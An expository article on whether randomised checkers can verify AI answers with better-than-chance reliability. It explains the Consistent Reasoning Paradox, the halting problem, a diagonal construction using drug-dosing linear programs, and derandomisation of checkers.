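# Randomised checkers of AI answers and the limits of probabilistic certainty

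## Checkers, coin tosses and what "probably correct" can mean

In the study of artificial intelligence, a checker is a program that takes a question and an AI model's answer to it and returns a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect". Checkers are needed because language models, the systems behind chatbots, sometimes produce wrong answers that look just like right ones, which researchers call hallucinations. A checker that never made a mistake would remove the problem, since users could throw away every answer that failed the check. A more modest goal is a checker guaranteed to be right 95% of the time.

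Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) asked in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* whether random choices could make an AI "almost sure", giving 95% as an example. They proved that random choices cannot do this for some simple arithmetic problems, because every checker, even one that tosses coins, has some input on which its chance of being right is one half or less. The phrase "95% of the time" has at least three meanings, and how much the proof rules out depends on which is intended.

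### What a checker has to get right

Bastounis and colleagues define the checker's task by fixing a model, a set of questions with numerical answers, and a tolerance of 0.1. The right verdict is "correct" if the model's answer is within 0.1 of a true solution, and "incorrect" otherwise. The model is an ordinary program that always stops with an answer and gives the same answer to a question every time. A checker can therefore get the answer by running the model, so its input can be the question alone.

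The phrase "a true solution" allows for questions with several right answers. If the question is "Name a prime number", 11 is correct even if the answer key says 7, so comparing an answer with the key is not always enough to check it. For a yes-or-no question, that comparison is enough.

### What programs can and cannot work out

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, set out what is still the standard mathematical model of a program. He based it on a person calculating on paper. His machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time. Its state and the scanned symbol together determine its next step, in which it may write or erase a symbol, move one square left or right, and change state. A table of such rules is a complete program. Turing's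 first example has four states and prints 0 1 0 1 0 1 without end.

Mathematicians now call this device a Turing machine. It can calculate anything an ordinary computer can, if it has enough tape and time. In modern accounts, the machine stops, or halts, when it has finished. A task is computable if some program halts with the right result on every input, however much time and memory it needs. Faster chips therefore can't help with a task that has been proved uncomputable.

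Turing also showed how to write any machine's table of rules as a single whole number, so one program can be the input to another. This makes it possible to state the best-known uncomputable task, the halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program would eventually halt on that input. Running the program answers the question only if it halts. While it is still running, an observer can't tell from waiting alone whether it will ever halt.

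*Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) gives the usual proof that no program can do better. Suppose a program H always returned the right answer. We could then build another program, q, that uses H. Given a program p, q runs H to find out whether p would halt with its own text as input. If H returns "yes", q loops for ever. If H returns "no", q halts at once. When q runs on its own text, a "yes" from H means that q halts, but q then loops for ever. If H returns "no", q halts. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

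Textbooks usually credit this result to Turing's 1936 paper, which proved that no program can determine whether a given machine will ever print a given symbol, a problem of equivalent difficulty. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the paper contains neither the halting problem nor this proof, and that Turing designed his machines to run for ever. The familiar argument appears in a 1952 book by Stephen Kleene, and the name "halting problem" in a 1958 book by Martin Davis. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

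The impossibility result applies only when a single program has to cover infinitely many inputs, and the same is true of limits on checkers. Any particular program either halts on a particular input or does not, so either a program that always prints "halts" or one that always prints "does not halt" gets that case right. For any finite list of cases, some program has the right answers stored in a table.

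The halting problem also shows that some models cannot have a perfect checker. Suppose a model always answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a program halts. Anyone with a perfect checker for that model could solve the halting problem by running the model, checking its answer, and reversing the answer if it was marked "incorrect". Bastounis and colleagues regard this kind of failure as a trivial consequence of the older theory. Their own theorem concerns problems that are strictly easier than the halting problem, so it does not just restate the older result.

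### Adding coin tosses

In his 1936 paper, Turing mentions but does not pursue machines whose rules sometimes leave the next move open, so they must wait for an outside operator to choose it. A randomised program replaces the operator with a coin toss. A randomised checker is a checker whose verdict may depend on coin tosses as well as on the input. Bastounis and colleagues model it as a Turing machine with an extra tape of random bits, which the machine can read but not alter. They allow biased coins as well as fair ones, provided a program can calculate the bias.

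Two runs of such a checker on the same question may end in different verdicts, so it makes no sense to call the checker simply right or wrong on that question. It has instead a success probability on that input: the chance, over the checker's own coin tosses, that its verdict is right. Write C(x, r) for the verdict on input x with random bits r, and T(x) for the right verdict. The success probability is

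s(x) = Pr_r [ C(x, r) = T(x) ].

The small r means that only the bits are random, while the input and the truth about it are fixed. A run that never halts gives no verdict and counts as a failure.

Computer scientists normally require a good success probability on each input separately. In the lecture notes *Randomized Computations*, Rao (2012) counts a randomised machine as computing a function only if it is right with probability at least two thirds on every input. The University of Waterloo's course notes, *Randomized Computation*, allow any fixed error rate below one half, again on every input. In a 1977 paper on probabilistic Turing machines, Gill required even less, defining a machine's output on an input as whichever result has a probability above one half.

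These thresholds differ less than they appear to. If a checker always halts and is right with probability two thirds on some input, the majority verdict of 23 runs with fresh coin tosses is right with probability above 95%. A checker with a success probability of 51% needs nearly 7,000 runs to reach the same level. At exactly one half, repetition doesn't help, because the majority of an odd number of fair coin tosses is itself a fair coin toss.

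One half is also the score of a checker that ignores the question, tosses a fair coin, and returns "correct" on heads and "incorrect" on tails. Whether the model's answer is correct or not, one side of the coin gives the right verdict, and that side comes up half of the time. So s(x) is exactly one half on every input, however hard the question.

Biasing the coin does not help. If the checker returns "correct" with probability q regardless of the answer, it succeeds with probability q on right answers and 1 − q on wrong ones. Unless q is exactly one half, one of these probabilities is below one half. For example, a checker that approves everything judges every right answer correctly but never catches a wrong one. A guarantee that covers every input is therefore informative only if it promises a success probability above one half.

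### Three meanings of "95% sure"

Suppose that a model gives 418 as the product of 17 and 24. The true product is 408. A randomised checker tosses a fair coin twice to pick one of the numbers 3, 5, 7 and 11, and then compares remainders. If it picks 5, for example, it finds that 17 leaves remainder 2 and 24 leaves remainder 4. Their product, 8, leaves remainder 3. The model's answer, 418, also leaves remainder 3, so the checker returns "correct", which is a mistake. With 3, 7 or 11 the remainders disagree and the checker returns "incorrect". The reason is that the model's answer is off by 10, and 5 is the only one of the four numbers that divides 10. (A program could of course just multiply 17 by 24. The cruder test is useful here because the chances are easy to count.)

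"95% sure" can mean that, for a fixed input, the checker has a 95% chance of being right over its coin tosses. This chance is the success probability defined above. It is three quarters for the answer 418, because three of the four equally likely picks expose the error. It is 1 for the answer 408, because a right answer always passes. It is zero for the answer 1,563, because the error is 1,155, which is 3 × 5 × 7 × 11, so the answer passes however the coins land. A 95% guarantee in this sense would have to hold for each of these inputs, so this checker cannot offer one.

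People also use "probably correct" for the share of correct verdicts over a stream of inputs. Suppose the model answers 100 multiplication questions, getting 80 right and missing the other 20 by 10 each. The checker passes all 80 right answers and catches, on average, 15 of the 20 wrong ones, so it averages 95 correct verdicts out of 100, although it has only a three-quarters chance of catching any given wrong answer. This share depends on the inputs as well as the checker. If only 20 of the answers were right and 80 were off by 10, the same checker would average 80 correct verdicts. If 95 were right and the other five were each off by 1,155, the share would again be 95%, but the checker would miss every error.

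Finally, "95% sure" can express a degree of belief about one answer, which changes with the user's evidence even though the answer stays the same. Suppose a user sees the answer 418 with the verdict "correct" and has not done the multiplication, but knows that 80 in 100 of the model's answers are right and the rest are off by 10. Among 100 such answers, all 80 right ones pass the check, and so do about five of the wrong ones. The user therefore has reason to be about 94% sure of this answer, since 80 of every 85 that pass are right. If the user then learns that the coin tosses selected 5, the figure falls back to 80%, because errors of 10 always pass that test and the verdict adds no information. If the user does the multiplication and finds that 418 is wrong, the figure falls to zero.

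Philosophers have long disagreed about what statements of probability mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* suggests that we might treat the rival interpretations as analyses of different concepts of probability. That approach fits the multiplication checker well. Its figures of 75%, 95% and 94% do not conflict, because each is the answer to a different question about the same program.

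Much of the dispute over whether an AI can be "almost sure" depends on which kind of probability is meant. The theorem of Bastounis and colleagues is about probability over the coin tosses for each fixed input. Their summary, that an AI will either know with complete certainty that it is correct or have no idea, suggests degrees of belief. A developer who reports that a checker is 95% accurate usually means that 95% of its verdicts on some test set were correct.

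Bastounis and colleagues hold that a checker is either certain or guessing, and that a trustworthy AI must be able to answer "I don't know". A second view is that developers can make errors rare across the inputs that arise in practice. A third is that a model can put its answers in a form that a checker can verify. A fourth is that the right goal is calibrated confidence, meaning that, for example, 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct.

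## The argument that no checker can beat a coin flip on every input

Bastounis and colleagues hold that a checker is either certain or guessing. They base this view on a group of theorems they call the Consistent Reasoning Paradox. They define consistent reasoning as the ability to handle questions that ask for the same thing in different words, such as "What is the time?" and "Tell me the time!" They prove that, for some problems in basic arithmetic, any AI that always answers and accepts every wording will answer infinitely many questions wrongly. They also prove that detecting those wrong answers is strictly harder than answering the questions, and that using randomness does not remove the difficulty.

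The result is strong because it holds even if the checker has unlimited time and memory and whoever wrote it studied the model's program beforehand. In one version, the checker also receives a correct answer to compare with the model's.

### Choosing between two drugs

One of their examples is a choice of drug doses. Suppose that a doctor can combine two drugs in any proportion. Write x1 and x2 for the amounts of drug 1 and drug 2, and a1 and a2 for the rates at which the drugs work. The combined effect has to reach a level of 1, and the doctor wants to give as little as possible in total:

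minimise x1 + x2 subject to a1·x1 + a2·x2 = 1, where x1 and x2 are zero or more.

Mathematicians call this a linear program, because it only multiplies the unknown amounts by fixed numbers and adds the results. Businesses solve linear programs with thousands of unknowns to plan deliveries and production. This one has two unknowns, and the solution is to use only the drug with the faster rate. If a1 is 0.5 and a2 is 0.4, the doctor needs 2 units of drug 1 or 2.5 units of drug 2, and any mixture requires a total between those amounts. The only right answer is 2 units of drug 1 and none of drug 2, written (2, 0).

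If both rates are 0.5, a unit of either drug has the same effect, so every mixture that adds up to 2 units is right, such as (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 1) or (0.3, 1.7).

The right answer can change suddenly when the rates change only slightly. It is (2, 0) for rates of 0.5 and 0.4999, but (0, 2) if the rates are swapped. Short decimals like these are easy to compare, so the sudden change causes trouble only when the rates are given in another form.

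### Numbers that arrive as programs

Many numbers, such as the square root of 2, have decimals that go on for ever without repeating. No question can include all the digits, but a short program can describe such a number completely by calculating it to any accuracy a user requests. Here, the user gives the program a whole number n, and the program returns a fraction within 2^−n of the number. If n is 10, the fraction is off by less than a thousandth.

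Bastounis and colleagues use this set-up, which they call the Markov model. The AI's input is the text of a program that describes the two rates. The AI can read the text, run the program, or both.

One number has infinitely many descriptions of this kind. Here are three programs that can describe the number 1/2:

- The simplest returns 1/2 on every request.
- Another adds up 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 and so on until the sum is close enough.
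- A third contains some other program, called p. On request n it runs p for n steps and returns 1/2 if p has not halted by then. If p has halted, say at step k, it returns 1/2 − 2^−k.

The program containing p describes 1/2 only if p runs for ever. If p halts at step k, the program describes 1/2 − 2^−k. Its earlier responses of 1/2 were still accurate enough, because their error of 2^−k is smaller than the permitted 2^−n for every request n below k. A program can therefore report 1/2 for a long time and then switch to a slightly smaller number while still meeting every accuracy requirement.

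This makes it hard to compare two rates. If they differ, an AI can eventually tell which is larger by requesting better and better approximations, but it can never confirm in this way that they are equal. After a million requests that returned only equal values, it knows only that any difference is extremely small. If it assumes a tie and picks a drug, it may pick the wrong one, although every mixture would be right if the rates really were equal.

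### What the theorem states about checkers

The theorem covers any model that always gives a plausible answer, meaning one that would be right, to within the tolerance of 0.1, if the two rates were tied. Some condition like this is necessary because if a model recommended 70 units of each drug every time, a program that always returned "incorrect" would be right about every answer.

Bastounis and colleagues prove that any deterministic checker that always halts returns the wrong verdict on infinitely many inputs. This holds even if the checker is given one true solution with each question.

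For randomised checkers, they prove that none has a success probability above one half on every input. In the notation used earlier, for every randomised checker there is an input x with

s(x) ≤ 1/2.

This part does not require the checker to halt on every run. Nobody can lower the limit of one half, because a fair coin toss achieves it on every input. Any checker must also fail to beat one half on infinitely many inputs. If it failed on only ten, its developer could store the right verdicts for those ten in a table, and the improved checker would beat one half on every input, which the argument rules out.

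A further version of the theorem also gives the randomised checker a true solution, but requires that the checker always halt and that its success probability on every input be at least some fixed number p above one half, such as 51%. The theorem again rules out any such checker. It does not address a checker whose margin over one half shrinks towards zero across inputs. Bastounis and colleagues describe randomised programs with access to an oracle, an outside source of information such as a supplied solution, as a particularly delicate part of the proof.

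A checker can fail even when it is given a true solution. Suppose that the model recommends drug 1 alone and the supplied solution is drug 2 alone. If drug 2 works slightly faster, the model is wrong. If the two drugs work at the same rate, both recommendations are right and the supplier happened to choose drug 2. The supplied solution is the same in both cases, so the checker can't use it to tell them apart. Had the supplier chosen drug 1, the checker could safely have returned "correct", but the guarantee has to hold for whichever true solution is supplied.

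Checking is, in one sense, harder than solving. A model given a solution can answer the question with no work by repeating it, but checking a different answer remains impossible.

### Building an input that defeats a checker

The proof for checkers without coins is a diagonal argument, which takes a given checker and builds an input on which that checker must be wrong. It lowers the required effect from 1 to 0.2 and uses rates at or very near 1/2. At a rate of exactly 1/2, either drug alone takes 0.4 units, because 1/2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If one drug has that rate and the other is slower, the only solution is to use the faster drug alone, which is (0.4, 0) for drug 1 and (0, 0.4) for drug 2. If both drugs have that rate, every mixture adding up to 0.4 is a solution.

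No answer can be within 0.1 of both (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4), because the two solutions differ by 0.4 in the amount of each drug. Two solutions within 0.1 of the same answer can differ by at most 0.2 in each amount.

Call the model M and the checker C. The input that defeats C is a program P, which describes two rates. When a user sends P the request n, P works through these steps:

1. It runs M on the text of P to find out what the model answers.
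2. It chooses a target, which is whichever of (0, 0.4) and (0.4, 0) is more than 0.1 away from the model's answer. If both are, it chooses (0, 0.4).
3. It runs C on the text of P, supplying the target as the true solution, to find out the verdict.
4. It stops all this after n steps in total. If there is no verdict yet, it returns 1/2 for both rates.
5. If C returned "correct" at step k, P returns 1/2 for the drug in the target and 1/2 − 2^−k for the other drug. If C returned "incorrect", P returns 1/2 for both rates.

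P needs a copy of its own text for this. The standard trick is to give P a template of itself and instructions for filling it in. The limit of n steps keeps P from looping forever. Whatever M and C do, P responds to every request, and its responses are always accurate enough to describe two definite rates. P is therefore a proper input, so M and C must both halt on it, and the simulation reaches a verdict at some step k.

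Suppose the model answers (0.4, 0), which is drug 1 alone. The target is (0, 0.4). If the checker returns "correct", P lowers the rate of drug 1 by 2^−k. Drug 2 is now faster, so the only solution is (0, 0.4), and both the model's answer and the checker's verdict are wrong.

If the checker returns "incorrect" instead, P leaves the rates tied forever. Every mixture that adds up to 0.4 is then a solution, including the model's (0.4, 0), so the verdict is wrong again. In both cases (0, 0.4) is a true solution, so P gave the checker correct help. The size of the solution doesn't reveal what P did, because P lowers only the losing rate and leaves the winning one at exactly 1/2.

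The same steps work for any other plausible answer:

| Model's answer | Target | If the verdict is "correct" | If the verdict is "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0) | (0, 0.4) | P lowers the rate of drug 1, so the answer is wrong | P leaves the tie, so the answer is right |
| (0, 0.4) | (0.4, 0) | P lowers the rate of drug 2, so the answer is wrong | P leaves the tie, so the answer is right |
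| (0.2, 0.2) | (0, 0.4) | P lowers the rate of drug 1, so the answer is wrong | P leaves the tie, so the answer is right |

The checker can read P's text, including the step that uses the checker's verdict against it. This doesn't help, because P uses whatever verdict the checker finally returns. If the checker tried to run P for long enough to see whether the rates separate, it would be running a copy of itself, which would be running another copy, and so on. A checker that waited for this to end before giving a verdict would never halt.

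The same table argument as before shows that C is wrong on infinitely many inputs. If C were wrong on only finitely many, storing the correct verdicts for them in a table would give a checker that is never wrong. But the construction would produce an input on which that checker is wrong too.

The proof for randomised checkers has one more step, which converts any checker that is right with probability greater than one half on every input into a checker that uses no randomness and is always right. The construction of P shows that no checker of the second kind exists, so no randomised checker can beat one half on every input.

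### The length of the failing input

Many impossibility proofs show only that a bad input exists, but Bastounis and colleagues also limit how long theirs can be. The failing input is no longer than the text of the model and the checker combined, plus 4,400 characters of code in MATLAB, a programming language for numerical work. P has to contain the model and the checker in order to run them, and the rest of its code fits on about two printed pages.

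The limit means that the failing input for a small model and a small checker is short enough to write on a laptop, so the theorem can't be dismissed by supposing that the bad inputs are too large to write down. For a large language model the total is much bigger, because the text of the model includes all the numbers it learned in training. A model with 100 billion such numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, far more than any chatbot accepts as a question. The theorem is about idealised models that accept questions of any length.

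How much the error matters in practice depends on what the user wants. If the simulation of M and C takes 1,000 steps, P lowers the rate of drug 1 by 2^−1000. A patient who took 0.4 units of drug 1 would then miss the required effect by too little for any instrument to measure. The model's answer is wrong, but for a doctor the drug it recommends works practically as well as the right one.

In other uses, people need to know which solution is best. Statisticians, for example, solve related optimisation problems to find out which of many variables explain a set of data. Two nearly tied solutions may contain different variables, and a researcher who gets the wrong solution will study the wrong variables.

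### Why this is more than the halting problem

P works much like the program q in the usual proof about the halting problem, which runs a supposed halting tester on itself and then does the opposite of what the tester predicts. Bastounis and colleagues still argue that their result is a new kind of impossibility, because the dosing problems are solvable if each has a single fixed wording.

To see why, take one tied problem, in which both rates are 1/2, and infinitely many others in which one rate is 1/2 and the other is slightly lower. Suppose that someone chooses one program text to describe each problem, in any way they like, and that the AI only receives those texts. Then there is an AI that is always right. It stores the text of the tied problem in memory and answers (0.4, 0) if the input matches. If the input doesn't match, the rates must differ, so the AI computes better and better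 approximations until it finds the larger one, and this search always ends. A perfect checker for these texts also exists, since it can identify the tie from memory and work out every other solution.

The method fails once the AI has to accept every wording, because infinitely many program texts describe the tied problem. They can't all be stored in a list, and no program can recognise them all.

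Every model that always answers must make mistakes here, as a version of P without the checker shows. This program runs the model on the program's own text and lowers the rate of whichever drug the model recommends more of. If the model recommends drug 1, drug 2 is therefore faster. If the model recommends equal amounts, the program lowers the rate of drug 1, and the model's answer is still more than 0.1 away from the solution.

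This contrast is the paradox in the name. An AI that handles only one wording of each problem can be right every time, but one that handles every wording of the same problems, as an intelligent person would try to do, must sometimes be wrong if it always answers.

The halting problem has no such solvable version. Each question "Does program p halt?" already has one standard wording, the text of p, yet no program answers all of these questions correctly.

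The halting problem is also harder than the dosing problem. Someone with an oracle for the halting problem could solve every dosing problem by asking whether a search for a difference between the two rates would ever halt. If so, they would run the search and pick the faster drug. If not, the rates would be tied and any mixture would do. An oracle for doses would not in general solve the halting problem, because a right dose doesn't reveal whether the rates are tied.

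Checking the doses, on the other hand, is as hard as the halting problem. For any program p, one can write a dosing problem in which both rates are 1/2, except that the rate of drug 1 drops by 2^−k if p halts at step k. A model that always answers (0.4, 0) is right if p runs for ever and wrong if p halts, so a perfect checker for this simple model would solve the halting problem. Judged by difficulty alone, the limit on perfect checkers is the halting problem in another form. Bastounis and colleagues add that the limit appears even for questions that are easier than the halting problem and that become fully solvable when each has one wording.

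The difficulty of checking also limits how far an AI can explain itself. If a plausible answer to a dosing question is wrong, the rates differ, and better approximations will eventually show it. Suppose that every right answer had a proof from some fixed set of reliable axioms. A checker could then alternate between searching for a difference in the rates, which would show that the answer is wrong, and searching for a proof that it is right. One search would always succeed, so the checker would always halt with the right verdict. No such checker exists, so some right answers have no proof from those axioms. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that an AI may answer a question correctly yet be unable to give a correct logical explanation of its answer.

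### The earlier work on numerical software

The theorem grew out of research on numerical software, where checkers have been used for decades. Programs that solve optimisation problems usually return an exit flag with each result, a short code that indicates whether the calculation succeeded. The exit flag is thus a checker's result for the program's own answer.

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) studied such verdicts in *The extended Smale's 9th problem*. In the 1990s, the mathematician Steve Smale drew up a list of problems for the twenty-first century. The ninth was to find a fast method for deciding whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution, and for computing one if it does. The paper extends this problem to numbers that a program can only access approximately, and to several related optimisation problems.

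Whether a problem can be solved may depend sharply on the accuracy that the user asks for. For any whole number K above 2, there are families of linear programs for which no algorithm can produce K correct digits on every input, although some algorithm can produce K − 1. Even a randomised algorithm cannot produce K correct digits with a fixed probability above one half on every input.

The dosing example has a simple version of the same threshold. With the tolerance at 0.1, no program gives acceptable doses for every wording. If the doctor could accept an error of 0.2 in each amount, the answer (0.2, 0.2) would be good enough whichever drug was faster, so no calculation would be needed. A developer may therefore be able to avoid the impossibility by promising less accuracy, at least for problems like this one.

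The 2021 work treats the source of the approximations as a black box. The program can request any number of digits but cannot inspect how they are produced. This makes impossibility easier to prove. A checker that halts has read only finitely many digits, so someone can change the rates beyond the last digit it read, and P does not need to contain a copy of the checker.

An AI, by contrast, can read the whole text of a question put to it. A checker might determine from the text of a program describing 1/2 that the program will always return 1/2. The black-box argument does not cover such a checker, so Bastounis and colleagues had to extend the older theory, including its treatment of checkers and of randomised programs, to inputs whose text can be inspected. The 2024 theorem is therefore more relevant to AI, because it rules out checkers that have access to the full text of the question.

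### From "pretty sure" to certain

In April 2026, the mathematician Anders Hansen, a co-author of both papers, presented the theorem in a new form in a talk at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge. Hansen (2026) said that an artificial superintelligence, meaning an AI that surpasses human intelligence, can rewrite itself to become 100% certain if it is "pretty sure", by which he means more than 50%. Bastounis has described the result in the same terms in his own talk.

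If an AI had a better than one-half chance of being right on every input in a collection, then a program that flips no coins could be right on all of them. Some collections, such as the dosing questions in every wording, have no such program. On those collections, the AI's chance of being right must be one half or less for at least one input.

"Pretty sure" here refers to the probability of success on each input, not the share of inputs answered correctly. An AI that scores 90% on a test may have no chance of getting the other 10% of the questions right, and the theorem then gives no way to make it certain. The theorem is trivial for an AI that uses no randomness, because its success probability on any input is either 0 or 1. If that probability is above one half on every input, the AI is already always right.

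Hansen draws a much larger conclusion from the theorem. He argues that any superintelligence must compute what he calls an indeterminacy function, which determines when the AI is correct and when it cannot answer with 100% confidence. He says that no modern chatbot has this mechanism, and that an AI without it will always hallucinate and can never become superintelligent.

The theorem supports the claim about hallucination if "always" means that some wrong answers will remain however good the AI becomes. An AI that answers every dosing question will get some of them wrong. The claim about superintelligence needs the further premise that an AI cannot surpass human intelligence while it still makes such mistakes. But people make mistakes too, and an AI could make far fewer than any person and still make some. Hansen himself links the theorem to Turing's remark that a machine expected to be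 infallible cannot also be intelligent, and he reads the paradox as showing that consistent reasoning requires fallibility. On that reading, a highly intelligent AI can still be wrong occasionally, and the mechanism is necessary only if people want to trust the AI never to give a wrong answer.

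## How a checker that beats a coin flip is rebuilt without coins

Hansen's claim that an AI can turn "pretty sure" into certainty rests on an algorithm in the proof by Bastounis and colleagues. The algorithm works because a checker's success probability depends only on its program and the input. If a checker returns "correct" on 17 of 32 equally likely sequences of coin tosses, anyone can find this out by running it on all 32 sequences, without tossing a coin.

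In computer science, derandomisation means turning a program that tosses coins into one that gives the right result without them. Bastounis and colleagues prove that any randomised checker can be derandomised if its success probability is above one half on every input.

### Counting the sequences

Different runs of a checker may need different numbers of tosses, and some runs may never end, so a program cannot simply wait for all of them. The rebuilt program works in rounds instead. On an input x it starts with t = 1 and does the following:

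1. It runs the checker on x once for each of the 2^t possible sequences of t tosses, and breaks off any run that has not finished after t steps.
2. For each verdict, it adds up the probabilities of the sequences that led to it.
3. If the total for one verdict is above one half, it returns that verdict and stops.
4. Otherwise it increases t by 1 and goes back to step 1.

A checker can read at most t tosses in t steps, so no run lacks a toss that it needs. With a fair coin, each sequence of t tosses has probability 2^−t, and the total for a verdict v in round t is

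w_t(v) = (number of sequences of t tosses that lead to v within t steps) / 2^t.

Suppose that a checker tosses a fair coin at every step. On some input, two heads lead to "correct", two tails lead to "incorrect", and all other runs continue. The third toss settles one more case, because heads, tails, heads also leads to "correct". Here are the first five rounds:

| Round t | Sequences | "Correct" | "Incorrect" | Unfinished |
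|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 16 | 7/16 | 5/16 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 32 | 17/32 | 11/32 | 1/8 |

In round 5 the total for "correct" passes one half, so the program returns "correct". The unfinished runs cannot change this result, because even if they all led to "incorrect", the total for "incorrect" would reach only 15/32.

The total for "correct" also cannot fall in a later round. Further tosses don't affect a run that has already finished, so its sequence splits into two longer ones, each with half the probability and the same verdict.

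### Why the program stops with the right verdict

Suppose the checker's success probability s(x) is above one half. Every run that returns the right verdict takes finitely many steps, so the program counts it from some round onwards. As t grows, the total for the right verdict therefore climbs towards s(x), so it passes one half in some round.

The total for the wrong verdict never gets that far. It cannot exceed the probability that the checker returns the wrong verdict, which is at most 1 − s(x):

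w_t(wrong verdict) ≤ 1 − s(x) < 1/2.

So the program always stops, and only the right verdict can stop it.

Bastounis and colleagues also allow biased coins, for which the algorithm can only approximate the totals. In round t it calculates each total to within 2^−t and stops only if the result is above 1/2 + 2^−t, so the true total is above one half even with the largest possible error. This stricter rule delays the stop, but the algorithm still stops eventually because 2^−t shrinks towards zero while the checker's margin over one half stays the same. The checker in the table would need one more round. In round 5 the total for "correct" only equals the threshold of 17/32, but in round 6 it is at least 34/64, which is above the threshold of 33/64.

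### What is special about one half

At most one verdict can have a probability above one half. With a lower threshold, the count could select the wrong verdict. For example, if a checker guaranteed only a 40% chance of being right, the wrong verdict could have a probability of 60%.

A success probability of exactly one half is not enough either. If the checker just tosses a fair coin, each verdict's total reaches 1/2 after the first round and stays there, so the rebuilt program never stops.

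The program works with any checker whose success probability is above one half, because it never uses the size of the margin. It may run for many more rounds with a checker that succeeds 50.0001% of the time than with one that succeeds 90% of the time, but the verdict is just as certain. The margin can also vary between inputs and get arbitrarily close to zero.

The program without coins can fail to reach a verdict even when the checker's right verdict is more likely than its wrong one. Suppose a checker returns the right verdict with probability 40% and the wrong one with probability 25%, and never halts in the remaining 35% of cases. The program cannot stop at 40%, because the unfinished runs might still produce the other verdict. To rule that out, it would have to establish that those runs never halt.

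The proof treats each input separately, so it also applies to a checker that is right with probability above one half on only some inputs. The rebuilt program is then always right on those inputs. On any other input, it always returns the wrong verdict if the checker gives that verdict with probability above one half. Otherwise, it may never stop.

### From the count to the coin-flip limit

If a randomised checker answered every dosing question correctly with probability above one half, it could be rebuilt as a program that uses no coins, always halts and is always right. The diagonal argument about drug doses shows that no such program exists, so no randomised checker can beat a coin flip on every dosing question.

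The same reasoning identifies a specific input on which a given randomised checker fails. The program P from the diagonal argument runs the rebuilt checker on P's own text. If the rebuilt checker returns a verdict, P adjusts the rates to make that verdict wrong. If it never returns one, P keeps returning 1/2 for both rates and so describes a tie, which is a valid dosing question. If the randomised checker had a success probability above one half on P, the rebuilt checker would stop with the right verdict, which happens in neither case. The success probability on P is therefore one half or less.

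This input doesn't have to be much longer than the one for a checker without coins. According to Bastounis and colleagues, rebuilding a checker adds at most 1,800 characters of MATLAB code. The rest of P takes up to 4,400, so the failing input is at most about 6,200 characters longer than the model and the randomised checker together.

As before, a table of right verdicts could repair any finite number of failures, so there must be infinitely many.

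### Questions with several right answers

The count relies on each input having only one right verdict. This is true of checking even when the question has many right answers. If a model answers "9" when asked for a prime number, the only right verdict is "incorrect".

Derandomising the model is harder. Suppose a randomised model, asked for a prime number, answers 2, 3 and 5 with probability 20% each and 9 with probability 40%. It is right 60% of the time, but it gives no single answer more than half the time, and its most common answer, 9, is wrong.

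Bastounis and colleagues give a second algorithm for such tasks, which needs some further conditions. One is that a single fixed answer must be right whenever a question has more than one right answer. The dosing questions in the diagonal argument meet this condition if the doctor wants exact doses, because both rates are 1/2 in every tie and so the same dose of drug 1 alone is right each time. The algorithm counts as before and returns any answer that passes one half. If all the runs finish and no answer has passed one half, it returns the fixed answer. This is safe because the model's success probability is above one half, so if the question had only one right answer, that answer would have passed. The question must therefore have more than one right answer, and the fixed answer is one of them.

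For this to work, the model must halt on every possible sequence of tosses, not just with probability 1. A program that tosses a coin until it gets heads halts with probability 1, but the all-tails sequence is still unfinished after every round, so the algorithm would never reach a round by which all the runs have ended. If the model halts on every infinite sequence, all the runs finish by some round. Otherwise there would be unfinished sequences of every length, and extending them one toss at a time would give an infinite sequence on which the model never halts.

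The success probability on every question must also be at least some known number p above one half. The algorithm has to conclude at the end that no answer's total passed one half, and with a biased coin it can only approximate the totals, so the error must be smaller than p − 1/2. If p is 51%, an error of 1/128 is small enough. With a fair coin the totals are exact, so any margin above one half is enough.

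Some tasks that do not meet these conditions need coins. One is to print an infinite sequence of zeros and ones that no ordinary program prints. A program without coins fails by definition, but a machine that prints its own coin tosses succeeds with probability 1. Its chance of matching a given program's output for ever is zero, and since programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the chances for all of them add up to zero. *Some Theorems on the Algorithmic Approach to Probability Theory and Information Theory* (2010) discusses a class of tasks that includes problems only machines with random numbers can solve. Some of these problems need few random numbers, and the machine can be as reliable as the user likes.

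Randomness can also produce sequences with a more definite structure. *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects* (2013) mentions a randomised machine that has a positive probability of printing a sequence with infinitely many ones, spaced so far apart that no program can calculate upper limits on all their positions. Many sequences fit this description, and the machine does not have to print a particular one. This differs from a checker's task, where each input has only one right verdict.

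### Counting every case or taking a sample

The usual way to make a randomised checker more reliable is to run it many times with fresh tosses and take the majority verdict. In practice, a developer would do this rather than try every sequence of tosses.

Suppose that the checker always halts and has a success probability of 1/2 + γ on some input. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent trials is likely to stray from its expected value, says that in n runs

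Pr[at most half of the verdicts are right] ≤ e^(−2γ²n).

To keep this probability below a chosen limit δ, it is enough to take

n = ln(1/δ) / (2γ²).

For a success probability of 60% and an error limit of 1%, γ is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and the formula gives about 230 runs. For a success probability of 50.1% and the same error limit, it gives about 2.3 million. Dividing the margin γ by ten multiplies the number of runs by a hundred. The formula overestimates the number of runs needed. To raise a checker's success probability from two thirds to 95%, it gives 54 runs, although 23 are enough.

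A developer who does not know the margin cannot use the formula to choose n. There is also no number of runs that can show with certainty which verdict a checker is more likely to return. If it returns "correct" 600 times in 1,000 runs, "correct" is very probably the more likely verdict. But a checker that returns "correct" with probability 49.9% could produce the same result, or even 1,000 "correct" verdicts in a row.

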